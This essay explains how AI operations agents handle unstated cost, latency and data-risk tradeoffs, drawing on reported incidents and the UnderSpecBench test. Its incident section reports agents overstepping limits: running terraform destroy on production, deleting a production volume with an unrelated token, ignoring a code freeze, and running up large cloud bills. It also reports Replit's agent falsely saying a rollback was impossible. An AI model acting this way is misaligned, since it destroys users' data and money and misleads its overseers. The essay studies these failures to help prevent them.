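# How AI operations agents should handle cost, latency and data-risk tradeoffs their users never specified

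## What an operations agent has to decide when nobody has set the priorities

An operations agent is an AI model that runs commands and calls cloud services to keep a live system working. It does tasks that on-call engineers used to do by hand, such as adding servers, changing database settings, rolling back a faulty release or deleting storage that looks unused. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into provisioning (creating resources), updating them as needs change, and monitoring them.

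The instruction that starts a job is usually short. A user, meaning the person or team that instructs the agent, might type that the checkout page is slow and needs fixing. This leaves out how much money a faster page is worth, whether a minute of downtime during the repair is acceptable, and whether the agent may take any risk with the order records. The agent's actions will settle all of these questions, whether or not anyone meant them to.

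### The loop, the harness and the approval prompt

An agent of this kind works in a loop, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes for the coding agents that engineers now use on infrastructure. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to a cloud provider's API. The harness, the software that gives the model tools and permissions, carries out the action and returns the result. The model reads the result and proposes the next step until the job ends. For the slow checkout page, it might query response times, look at memory use, read the configuration and then restart something. Of these steps, the restart is the one that can hurt somebody, because the others only read information.

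The harness also determines which commands wait for a person. Microsoft sells an operations agent called Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running). According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can run any command in Azure's command line, and read-only commands run immediately. For commands that change the infrastructure, Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on live systems, although it lists Autonomous as the default for an incident response plan. Permissions, which are separate from the run mode, determine which resources the agent can reach at all.

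Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a finer scale of permissions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode, where the agent stops before most edits and commands; a mode that lets file edits through; a mode that only plans; auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place; and a mode that bypasses nearly all checks. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, which also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

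Even a strict approval mode gives users limited control over priorities, because the agent asks for approval only after it has chosen an action. In Microsoft's example, the agent finds an application running slowly for lack of memory, proposes a restart, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Adding memory would cost money but might avoid the downtime, yet the agent asks the user only to approve or reject the restart. Microsoft notes that the same symptom may lead to a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, depending on the evidence, but evidence about a machine doesn't show whether the user would consider half a minute of downtime worse than a larger bill.

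### Stating how good is good enough

Operations teams partly solve this problem by writing down targets in advance. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a service level objective (SLO) as a target value, or range of values, for some measured property of a service. A typical SLO is to answer 99.9% of requests within 300 milliseconds. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the SLO permits over a period. Google's *Embracing Risk* treats this budget as something a team can use. If the SLO for a quarter is 99.999% and a fault causes 0.0002% of the expected requests to fail, the fault has used a fifth of the budget. Developers may keep releasing new versions while some budget remains, and when it is gone they stop and work on stability.

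Speed targets usually refer to tail latency, or p99, which is the response time that 99% of requests beat. An average can look acceptable even when one request in twenty takes a second, and more requests are slow when each depends on many machines. Dean and Barroso give an example in *The Tail at Scale* (2013) in which each server typically responds in 10 milliseconds, but one response in a hundred takes a second or more. If a request has to collect answers from 100 such servers, the chance that all of them are quick is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%, so about 63% of requests take a second or more.

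With a service level objective (SLO), an agent can tell when to stop. Google's chapter on SLOs says that without one, you would not know whether or when to take action. But many services have no SLO, or have one for uptime and none for cost.

### What a faster service costs

The simplest model in queueing theory shows why speed costs money at all. Imagine one server with an unlimited waiting line. Requests arrive at random and take random times to handle, and the server takes them in order of arrival. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* derives the average time a request spends waiting and being served:

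mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

If a server can handle 100 requests a second, its mean response time is 1/20 of a second, or 50 milliseconds, when 80 requests arrive each second. At 95 arrivals it is 1/5 of a second, or 200 milliseconds, so increasing traffic by less than a fifth makes the service four times slower. Splitting the 95 arrivals evenly over two servers gives each 47.5 and cuts the mean to 19 milliseconds, at twice the price. *Analysis of A Single Queue* (Jain, 2015) gives a formula for p99 response time, which is the mean multiplied by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 times the mean.

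| Arrivals per second | Servers | Mean response time | p99 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 50 ms | 230 ms | 1 unit |
| 95 | 1 | 200 ms | 921 ms | 1 unit |
| 95 | 2, half the traffic each | 19 ms | 88 ms | 2 units |

Real traffic is burstier than this and real servers are less regular, so the figures are only a guide to the shape of the curve. That shape matters here because a little slack helps more the closer a server runs to its capacity.

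An agent ought to look first for speedups that need so little extra hardware or traffic that hardly anyone would object to them. If the two servers draw from one shared queue instead of splitting the traffic, the mean falls to about 13 milliseconds according to Jain's formula for several servers, with no extra hardware. In a Google test that Dean and Barroso report, sending a second copy of a request to another machine when the first had not answered within 10 milliseconds cut 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with 2% more requests.

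After that, technical facts alone can't determine which row of the table is right. An SLO can settle the choice. If the target is a p99 of 300 milliseconds, one server is enough up to about 84 arrivals a second, and a second server is needed beyond that. Without a target, the answer depends on a tradeoff weight, which is how much of one good the user would give up for another. Users who make the same complaint about a slow checkout page could have different weights. Suppose the second server costs $100 a month and cuts mean latency by 181 milliseconds at 95 arrivals a second, but by only 33 at 80. A user who would pay $1 a month for each millisecond saved should buy it at 95 arrivals but not at 80. One who would pay $5 should buy it in both cases, and one who would pay 30 cents should buy it in neither.

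Even a fixed price per millisecond is a simplification. Dean and Barroso write that systems feel more fluid when they respond within 100 milliseconds, so the cut from 50 to 17 milliseconds may make no difference to the person waiting for the page.

### Paying in uptime, or in data

An operations agent also has to weigh uptime against money and speed, and uptime gets much more expensive as the target rises. According to Google, one more step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before it. A service with a target of 99.99% can be down for 52.56 minutes a year. In Google's example, a service with $1 million in revenue improves from 99.9% to 99.99%. The extra 0.09% of successful requests brings in $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. This calculation assumes that every request has equal value and that a failed request is lost revenue,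 but nobody has a comparable figure for a company's internal payroll system.

An agent can often make a system faster or cheaper by accepting more risk to its data, sometimes through an ordinary configuration change. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, normally confirms a transaction only once the record of it is safely on disk. *Non-Durable Settings*, a page in its manual, explains that a site that doesn't need this guarantee can run much faster without it, and lists settings to change. The risk varies widely between them. With synchronous_commit off, a crash may lose some recent transactions that the database had already reported as complete, but the rest of the data stays consistent, according to the manual. The fsync setting makes the database flush its writes to disk, and switching it off can leave the whole database corrupt if the operating system crashes.

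Backups and standby copies involve the same kind of tradeoff. AWS's *Defining your DR strategy* describes four ways to prepare for disaster recovery. The cheapest keeps only backups, so a company may lose hours of data and need up to a day to recover. The most expensive runs a complete second copy of the system in another region and loses almost nothing. The two options in between have losses measured in minutes or tens of minutes. An agent that removes a standby copy to save money exposes the company to larger losses. If it changes a backup from every six hours to every twelve, it doubles the maximum amount of data a failure can destroy.

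These tradeoffs are awkward for an agent told to improve things because the benefits appear at once, while the harm appears only if there is a crash, which may never happen. Until then, response times fall, the bill shrinks and every chart improves. Good dashboard results are therefore no evidence that the user would have agreed to the tradeoff.

Sometimes an agent should sacrifice availability to protect users' data. Google describes a fault in a contacts application that shows one user's private contacts to another, and concludes that taking the whole service down would be appropriate while engineers find the cause. An agent that had learned to always keep services running would make the wrong choice here.

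### Four gaps in an instruction

An underspecified instruction leaves out something the agent needs to know to do what the user wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up the old database copies and save some money. The action is unclear, since cleaning up could mean deleting the copies, compressing them or moving them to cheaper storage. The target is also unclear, since "old" may fit a dozen copies, including one a colleague still uses. There may be an unstated limit, such as a legal duty to keep the last quarter's backups. The agent also doesn't know how to weigh savings against recovery time, because nobody has said how much slower a recovery the user would accept for each dollar saved.

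Researchers have studied the first three of these gaps much more closely than the missing weight. Ji and colleagues vary how clearly an instruction states the action, how precisely it identifies the target and how far the effects could spread. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes information about goals, constraints, inputs or context, and *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses goals, context and constraints. None of them treats the weight as a separate gap. Setting a limit does not supply the weight, though the two are easy to confuse. One example in *LHAW* is a request to book a reasonable flight, where the missing piece is the budget. A budget of $400 would still not tell the agent whether to take the direct flight at $350 or the one with two stops at $200.

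Unclear actions and targets have caused real damage, including deleted production databases, but the user at least had a particular copy in mind. A limit usually exists too, in a contract or a policy. A weight, such as how much the user would pay to reduce latency, may not exist until a choice forces the user to think about it. A wrong weight is also harder to notice afterwards. Huang and colleagues found that when constraints were unclear, agents completed tasks almost as often as before (2.1 percentage points less), but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. They could count the violations because they had a list of rules to check against. An agent that misjudges how much latency matters relative to cost breaks no rule, and its work looks finished.

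### Ask, hold back or infer

When a user hasn't said how much cost, latency or data risk matters, an agent can ask, choose a conservative default (the option the user would regret least if the guess is wrong), or infer what the user would want and act on that.

The argument for asking is that the user has information the agent lacks, and mistakes are expensive. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues, 2026) studied requests for cloud systems, such as one to make database reads faster for customers in other regions. Such a request states a goal but leaves out details, and a model that silently fills them in from its own assumptions can produce a plausible configuration that the user did not want. The standard validation tool does not catch this, since about 90% of the configurations in the study passed it whether or not they matched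 the user's intent. Testing a configuration by deploying it creates infrastructure that costs money and can be hard to undo.

Pu and colleagues identify three drawbacks of asking the user: the interruption, the delay while work stops, and the loss of trust if the agent asks too often. A conservative default avoids the interruption and the delay. It works when nobody is awake to answer, and the agent only has to recognise which mistakes would be irreversible, without knowing the user's priorities. For the slow checkout page, an agent could rent a second server until the morning and leave the durability settings alone, at worst wasting one night's rent. But an option that is safe for data can be expensive, and a cheap one can put data at risk.

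Most gaps have an obvious answer that an agent can infer, and a competent colleague would not ask about them. Pu and colleagues label a gap benign when agents reliably fill it correctly in repeated trials, and they found enough of these to make them a category in their benchmark. Model developers expect this kind of competence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the term "background desiderata" for standards that a user holds without stating them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model doing agentic work to fill in details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

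I would not read these as rival doctrines, and neither does OpenAI.

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. At 95 arrivals a second, for example, the user who would pay $1 per millisecond and the user who would pay $5 both want the second server, so an agent can go ahead without knowing which of them it is working for. At 80 arrivals, only one of them wants it, so the agent has a reason to find out.

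An operations agent may be working for several people at once. Microsoft's *User roles* separates those who may request an action from those who may approve it and those who may change the agent's configuration, and the budget owner may be someone else. A developer with a deadline wants the page to load fast today, while the finance department sees the bill at the end of the month. The customers whose orders are in the database have no part in the conversation, but they would care a great deal about losing those orders.

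Google faced this problem long before AI agents, with Bigtable, a storage system that many of its teams share. Teams serving live requests wanted the request queue to be almost always empty so that Bigtable could handle each request on arrival, while teams running large analyses wanted it never to be empty so that the machines were never idle. No single setting could suit both, so Google offered two kinds of cluster, the slower costing perhaps 10 to 50% as much as the faster, and let each team choose. An agent that changes a shared system at one team's request makes that choice for the other teams too.

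## What went wrong in real deployments

Six incidents reported between July 2025 and September 2026 are described in enough detail to trace the agent's decision from the instruction to the loss. Some of the agents are coding tools and one did accounting, but all ran commands or made paid calls on live systems. In most cases, the instruction left out something the agent needed. Replit's agent is the exception, because its user had already forbidden any change.

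### DN42: a deadline and no budget

DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise the routing technology that runs the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) quotes an AI agent's first message to the project, posted on 9 May 2026. The agent wrote that its user had asked it to register, get fully connected and create an index of the network. The deadline was the following week, when its AWS key would expire. This is the agent's paraphrase, and the user's own wording may have contained more.

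The message includes no budget, and the deadline is its only indication of how fast the scan had to run. It also gives no indication of whether the other members would mind a stranger's software probing their machines. Judging by the chat Lan Tian reproduces, some did.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent had full access to the user's AWS account and no spending limit. Its one restriction was that it could not write code in git repositories without explicit permission. It followed this restriction and asked DN42's administrators to create the registration files for it. Whoever set the restriction had considered the risk to repositories, but apparently not how much the agent could spend.

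The agent decided that the job needed five of AWS's m8g.12xlarge machines, along with load balancers and other services. Each machine had 48 virtual processors and a network capacity of 22.5 gigabits a second. The agent aimed to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity", but the five machines could carry 112.5 gigabits a second, more than five times that speed. A scan can start again after a crash, so it has less need for redundancy than a shop that loses sales whenever it is offline. The agent then applied its deployment template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole set of machines.

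The user noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. The billing pages would not have given much earlier warning, because AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a rented server at $5 a month could have done the work. The agent may not be responsible for the whole bill, since Lan Tian's post has sections on "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" and on trying traps for language models against the agent.

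The obvious question for the agent to ask was how much it could spend on the scan. Including prices would have made the question more useful, because someone who delegates a job like this may not know what five large machines cost. Given a choice between a $5 server and a cluster costing thousands of dollars a day, hardly anyone would have picked the cluster for a hobby project.

The agent could have made the right tradeoff without asking, because almost no plausible weighting of money against speed justifies what it built. The user concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", which is partly fair, but a better agent with the same access would still have had no budget to work to. DN42's members banned the agent and made a rule that only real people may take part.

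### DataTalks.Club: a change of method

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and related subjects. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata, he described how he lost the DataTalks.Club database. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform lists the resources it controls in a state file.

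Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. He overruled it because sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without the file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped the process partway.

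He then told the agent to use AWS's command line to identify the new resources, because he wanted to delete only those and leave production alone. The target and the limit were clear, but he had not said what the agent should do if it could not finish the deletions that way.

The agent could run Terraform commands on the account that held the production system. Grigorev had copied the old Terraform folder across so that the agent could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the archived one. The archived file listed the entire course platform, so the agent could now destroy the production system in one step.

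The agent reported that it could not complete the deletions and would instead run "terraform destroy", which deletes every resource listed in the state file. It said this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found the reasoning logical and let the agent continue.

The command deleted the whole production system, including the database, the private network and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table, and its automated snapshots disappeared with it. Around midnight Grigorev bought a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own console and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The support plan costs more than the $10 he had hoped to save if his AWS bill is more than $100 a month.

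Grigorev had accepted a more complicated setup to save a few dollars a month. That stated preference for lower costs could not justify what the agent did later, because it did not imply that he would risk the course records for a tidier cleanup. Before changing its method, the agent should have asked, "terraform destroy will delete everything in this state file, including the production database. Should I continue?"

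The agent announced the change before making it. It gave a reason for the new command but didn't list what the command would delete, so Grigorev saw nothing to object to. To list the deletions, the agent would first have had to read the state file.

Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands and for relying on backups he had never tested. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

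### AWS Cost Explorer: two accounts of one outage

Cost Explorer, the tool AWS customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in one region in December 2025. Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about why.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper, whose account GeekWire summarises, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee described the outages to the newspaper as "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

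Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused it. The interruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools reportedly had the permissions of a human operator, and AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards.

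The two sides also disagree about which part of Amazon a second outage affected. The *Financial Times* reported that AI tools had been involved in at least two outages, and Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, dates both outages to December, while GeekWire's summary places them in "recent months".

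The argument resurfaced in March 2026 over a wider set of incidents at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had initially listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

Both accounts of the December outage can be true. The misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did that instead of repairing it. Amazon didn't discuss that choice in its rebuttal. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether an experienced engineer would have chosen to.

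Neither side has published the instruction, so we are partly guessing at what it left out. The most likely omission is how much downtime the repair could cause. Thirteen hours of downtime would use up almost 15 years of error budget under a 99.99% uptime target. But Cost Explorer is a reporting tool, and many customers can wait a day to look at a spending chart. The same downtime would have been far worse for a service that takes orders.

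Kiro could have asked the engineers whether they would accept several hours without the service or preferred a slower repair that kept it running. It would have had to estimate the downtime first.

### PocketOS: a staging task that reached production

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task. The task involved the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them.

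The agent ran into a credential mismatch that its task instructions did not cover. It did have a general rule, which it later quoted, never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Deleting a storage volume through a cloud provider's API is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it, though its purpose clearly did.

The agent had much more access than the task required. PocketOS rented its infrastructure from Railway. In a file unrelated to the task, the agent found a Railway API token, which works like a password. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete production storage. He says Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist but concedes that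 the process did not make it obvious which one to choose.

The agent used this token to delete a volume that it assumed only staging used. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent called deleted the volume immediately.

Sources disagree on the date of the deletion. Crane's post puts it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April 2026, which would be 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

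They disagree more seriously on how much data PocketOS lost. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the newest backup he could use was three months old. Customers were arriving on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

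Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the restoration took about an hour, from separate disaster backups, once Railway's chief executive had responded that weekend. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Little or no data was therefore probably lost for good, though the main source for this is Railway, whose API had allowed the deletion. The deletion still caused more than a day of disruption and a lot of manual work.

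Older versions of the story still circulate. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that PocketOS had to fall back on the three-month-old backup, but also quotes a Railway employee who says the company restored the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated database entry, lists "significant data loss".

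The recovery also depended on the kind of deletion. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had deleted the tables inside a database asked for the same recovery. The reply described the two cases as very different, because Railway keeps a safeguard against the deletion of a whole volume. If the PocketOS agent had emptied the database but left the volume in place, PocketOS's customers might never have got their bookings back.

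The agent should have checked which environments used the volume before asking Crane anything, because it could look that up itself. Then it should have asked something like, "The staging credentials don't match. Can you give me new ones?" A user would respond to that by supplying a password, so deleting a volume would not come up.

### The accounting agent: thousands of small purchases

In September 2026 Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business, published *AI risk and resilience*, a report on the risks of AI in companies. Most of it concerns attackers, but in one case an AI agent ran up a $50,000 cloud bill with no attacker involved. Pogorelec (2026) made this case the headline of her coverage, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells it in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

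A global financial services company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger by finding entries that did not match and working out why. Churchill argues that the task was underspecified because nobody had told the agent what would count as going too far. The agent had no indication of how much one reconciled entry was worth or when to leave an entry for a person.

The agent could read and write the company's internal billing databases directly and make paid API calls. It came across a corrupted null value, a field that held neither data nor a proper marker for "empty". The formatting tool it used on the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record, making new paid calls on each attempt.

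One agent made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges, and disrupted live business transactions. The DN42 agent ran up an eighth of that amount in about a day.

On these figures, each call cost about $3, too little to justify interrupting anyone, so an agent that asks only before big purchases would never have asked. The cost came from thousands of separate decisions to retry. An agent in this position should ask after a few failures, "I can't read this record, and each further attempt costs about $3. Should I continue, or will you look at it?" Someone in the accounts department could probably have dealt with the record for less than the price of a hundred calls.

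The case is harder to check than the others because the company is anonymous and no employee has described it publicly. Churchill runs agents himself and recommends a hard spending ceiling, but he took his facts from the Mandiant report and Pogorelec's coverage, so his article does not independently confirm them.

### Replit: an order the agent ignored

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's platform, where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Fortune reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", which prohibited any change to the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

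For the decision that mattered, the action, the target and the limit were all clear, and the limit covered everything. The agent still had access to the live database, and it deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

The instruction already required the agent to ask, but the agent disregarded it, so better judgment about unstated priorities would not have helped. The remedy would have to be training the model to obey or keeping it away from the live database. Soon afterwards, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and production databases.

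PocketOS falls somewhere between Replit and DN42. The agent had been told not to run destructive commands, so Crane treats it as a plain case of broken rules. But the rule mentioned only git, the task gave no guidance on a credential mismatch, and the agent assumed that the volume belonged to staging. Either stricter obedience or a simple check of the volume might have prevented the deletion.

### The six cases compared

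| Case | What the instruction left open | What the agent did | Loss | Question that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42, May 2026 | Budget; how fast to scan | Started five very large machines, then duplicated them | $6,531, later $1,894 | Is a $5 server enough, or do you want to spend thousands? |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | What to do if the chosen deletion method failed | Ran terraform destroy with a state file that listed production | About 24 hours offline; AWS costs up 10% | This will delete the production database. Continue? |
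| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Probably the acceptable downtime (instruction not public) | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | Reportedly 13 hours, one service in one region | Can the service be down for hours, or should I repair it in place? |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | What to do about mismatched credentials | Deleted a volume that held production data | More than 30 hours of disruption; data later restored | Can you give me new staging credentials? |
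| Accounting agent, reported September 2026 | How much to spend on one bad record | Repeated paid calls in a loop | About $50,000; disrupted transactions | Should I keep trying, or will you look at it? |
| Replit, July 2025 | Nothing relevant; the user had frozen all changes | Deleted live data | Data on over 1,200 executives, later recovered | None; the agent already had orders to ask |

The last column was written with hindsight. Grigorev had already rejected one piece of good advice from his agent that week, and he did not stop the agent when it announced `terraform destroy`. A clearer warning would probably have stopped him, but a tired user at eleven at night might have approved the command anyway.

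In four of the five cases where the instructions left a gap, the agent changed its approach, or persisted with a failing one, after something had gone wrong. Grigorev's agent could not finish its deletions, the PocketOS agent met a credential mismatch, and the accounting agent's formatting tool failed. Kiro, according to the newspaper, was resolving an issue when it decided to start over. The users had described the job as they expected it to go, and had not foreseen the point at which the agent made the harmful choice. Only the DN42 agent made its expensive choice in the original plan, where the user would have caught it if the agent had asked before starting.

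### Why incident reports are weak evidence about agents in general

People rarely write about an agent that restarted the right server or asked a sensible question, so reports of failures cannot show how often agents fail. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Chandler cites a larger count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. Many of those actions may have caused no loss of money or data.

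Neither figure comes with the number of tasks that agents carried out. Cyera's 188 cases would mean that about one task in 530 went wrong if agents carried out 100,000 tasks, but about one in 530,000 if they carried out 100 million. Comparing agents with human engineers would also require the failure rate for people, who delete production databases too. Amazon argues that the Cost Explorer outage could have happened with any tool, but gives no figures for this comparison.

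The published cases also overrepresent mistakes that people notice quickly. A deleted database or a $50,000 bill attracts attention within hours. An agent that rents a server twice as large as the user would have wanted may waste $100 a month for years. Neither that waste nor a weakened durability setting is likely to appear in an incident report, so the six cases don't show that destructive commands are the whole problem.

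People who report these incidents often have something at stake. Crane wrote while his customers were still without their records, Railway and Amazon were defending their own products, and Cyera sells protection against the incidents it counts. Their accounts may still be true, but admissions against their own interest, such as Abdelwahab's about Railway's tokens, deserve more weight than their defences.

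The agents' own explanations deserve less weight than they have received, because a language model asked an accusing question about a disaster tends to produce a plausible apology, whether or not it describes what led to the action. After the deletion, Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had done it, and the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as a confession, but it may not describe what led to the deletion. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software failures, also suggests that the right question could get the model to confess to something it hadn't done.

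What an agent says after a failure can be misleading. Replit's agent said a rollback was impossible, which turned out to be wrong. It also said it had panicked, which nobody can check. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone.

Parts of an explanation can still be useful if someone checks them against other records. A log of the PocketOS session would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it deleted the volume. An explanation an agent wrote before it acted is also better evidence than one it wrote afterwards. Grigorev's agent gave its reason for using terraform destroy before it ran the command, when nobody had accused it of anything. That reason does not prove what caused the choice, but it shows what the agent told its user while he could still have stopped it.

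## How often agents guess in controlled tests

Controlled tests record the number of attempts, which incident reports lack. Researchers give an agent the same job many times, change what the request says, and count how often it acts, asks or stops. The tests put no real data at risk and usually use a program as the user, so the rates will not carry over directly to live systems. But the tests can separate the effect of a vague request from the effect of a hard task.

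### UnderSpecBench: one system, 32 requests

The test closest to real operations work is UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues published in July 2026. It has 69 families of tasks, such as rolling back a staging release, deleting stale branches from a code repository and silencing a known alert. The team based each family on a documented incident, a published vulnerability or the known behaviour of a tool. The tasks that destroy data, for example, are based on GitLab's deletion of its own production database in 2017.

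For each family, the team wrote one complete request by hand and produced 31 others from it by substituting phrases. The requests differ in three features:

- Clarity of intent has four levels. The clearest request states the action in full, and the vaguest leaves the agent to judge whether the user wants it to act at all.
- Certainty of target has four levels, from the exact name of one object to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several.
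- Blast radius, which is how much of a system a wrong action would affect, has two levels. The request places the operation either on a contained development system or on a shared or production one.

This gives 32 requests per family and 2,208 in all. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same throughout, so only the wording can explain a change in the agent's behaviour.

The team ran the agents in sealed containers and switched off approval prompts. Git and other light tools were real, while heavier ones, such as the command line for Kubernetes (a system that runs software across many machines), were imitations with realistic output. A script compared the system's state before and after each run, so an agent got no credit for merely saying it had finished. A run was a safe success if the agent made the intended change and no other. The agent crossed a boundary if it changed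 the wrong object or used a broader or more destructive command than the job needed, even on the right object.

### Most agents act on what they have

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of three models and three harnesses. In runs where the agent changed something, it crossed at least one boundary 55.8 to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. In their abstract, they mistakenly give this range as a share of all runs, but the range for all runs is 27.0 to 46.3%.

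| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed, as share of acted runs | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
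| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

Four of the five combinations went wrong in a similar share of the runs where they acted, so the total damage depended mostly on how often they acted. DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked, and it had both the most safe successes and the most boundary violations. A company that compared agents by the number of safe successes would have chosen it.

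How the request identified the target mattered more than anything else in it. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% when the request named the object to 8.6% with the vaguest reference, and changes to a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Part of this fall was unavoidable, because if "the old one" fits several objects, no agent can know which one the user means, and a guess will usually be wrong. But agents were only about a sixth less likely to act with the vaguest reference (59.5% of runs) than with the object's name (70.9%), even though they had lost nearly all the information about what to change.

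Vague intent did less harm, because an agent that knew the object could often work out what the user wanted done with it. Among runs where agents acted, safe successes fell from 50.9% with the clearest wording to 29.4% with the vaguest. Even when the target was fully named, agents went beyond the scope of the job in 31.4% of the runs where they acted.

### Why danger alone prompts few questions

Agents in UnderSpecBench acted almost as often when the possible loss was larger, though a larger possible loss should make an uncertain agent more willing to stop. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. The share of those runs that ended in a safe success was also nearly the same, at 42.4% and 43.0%.

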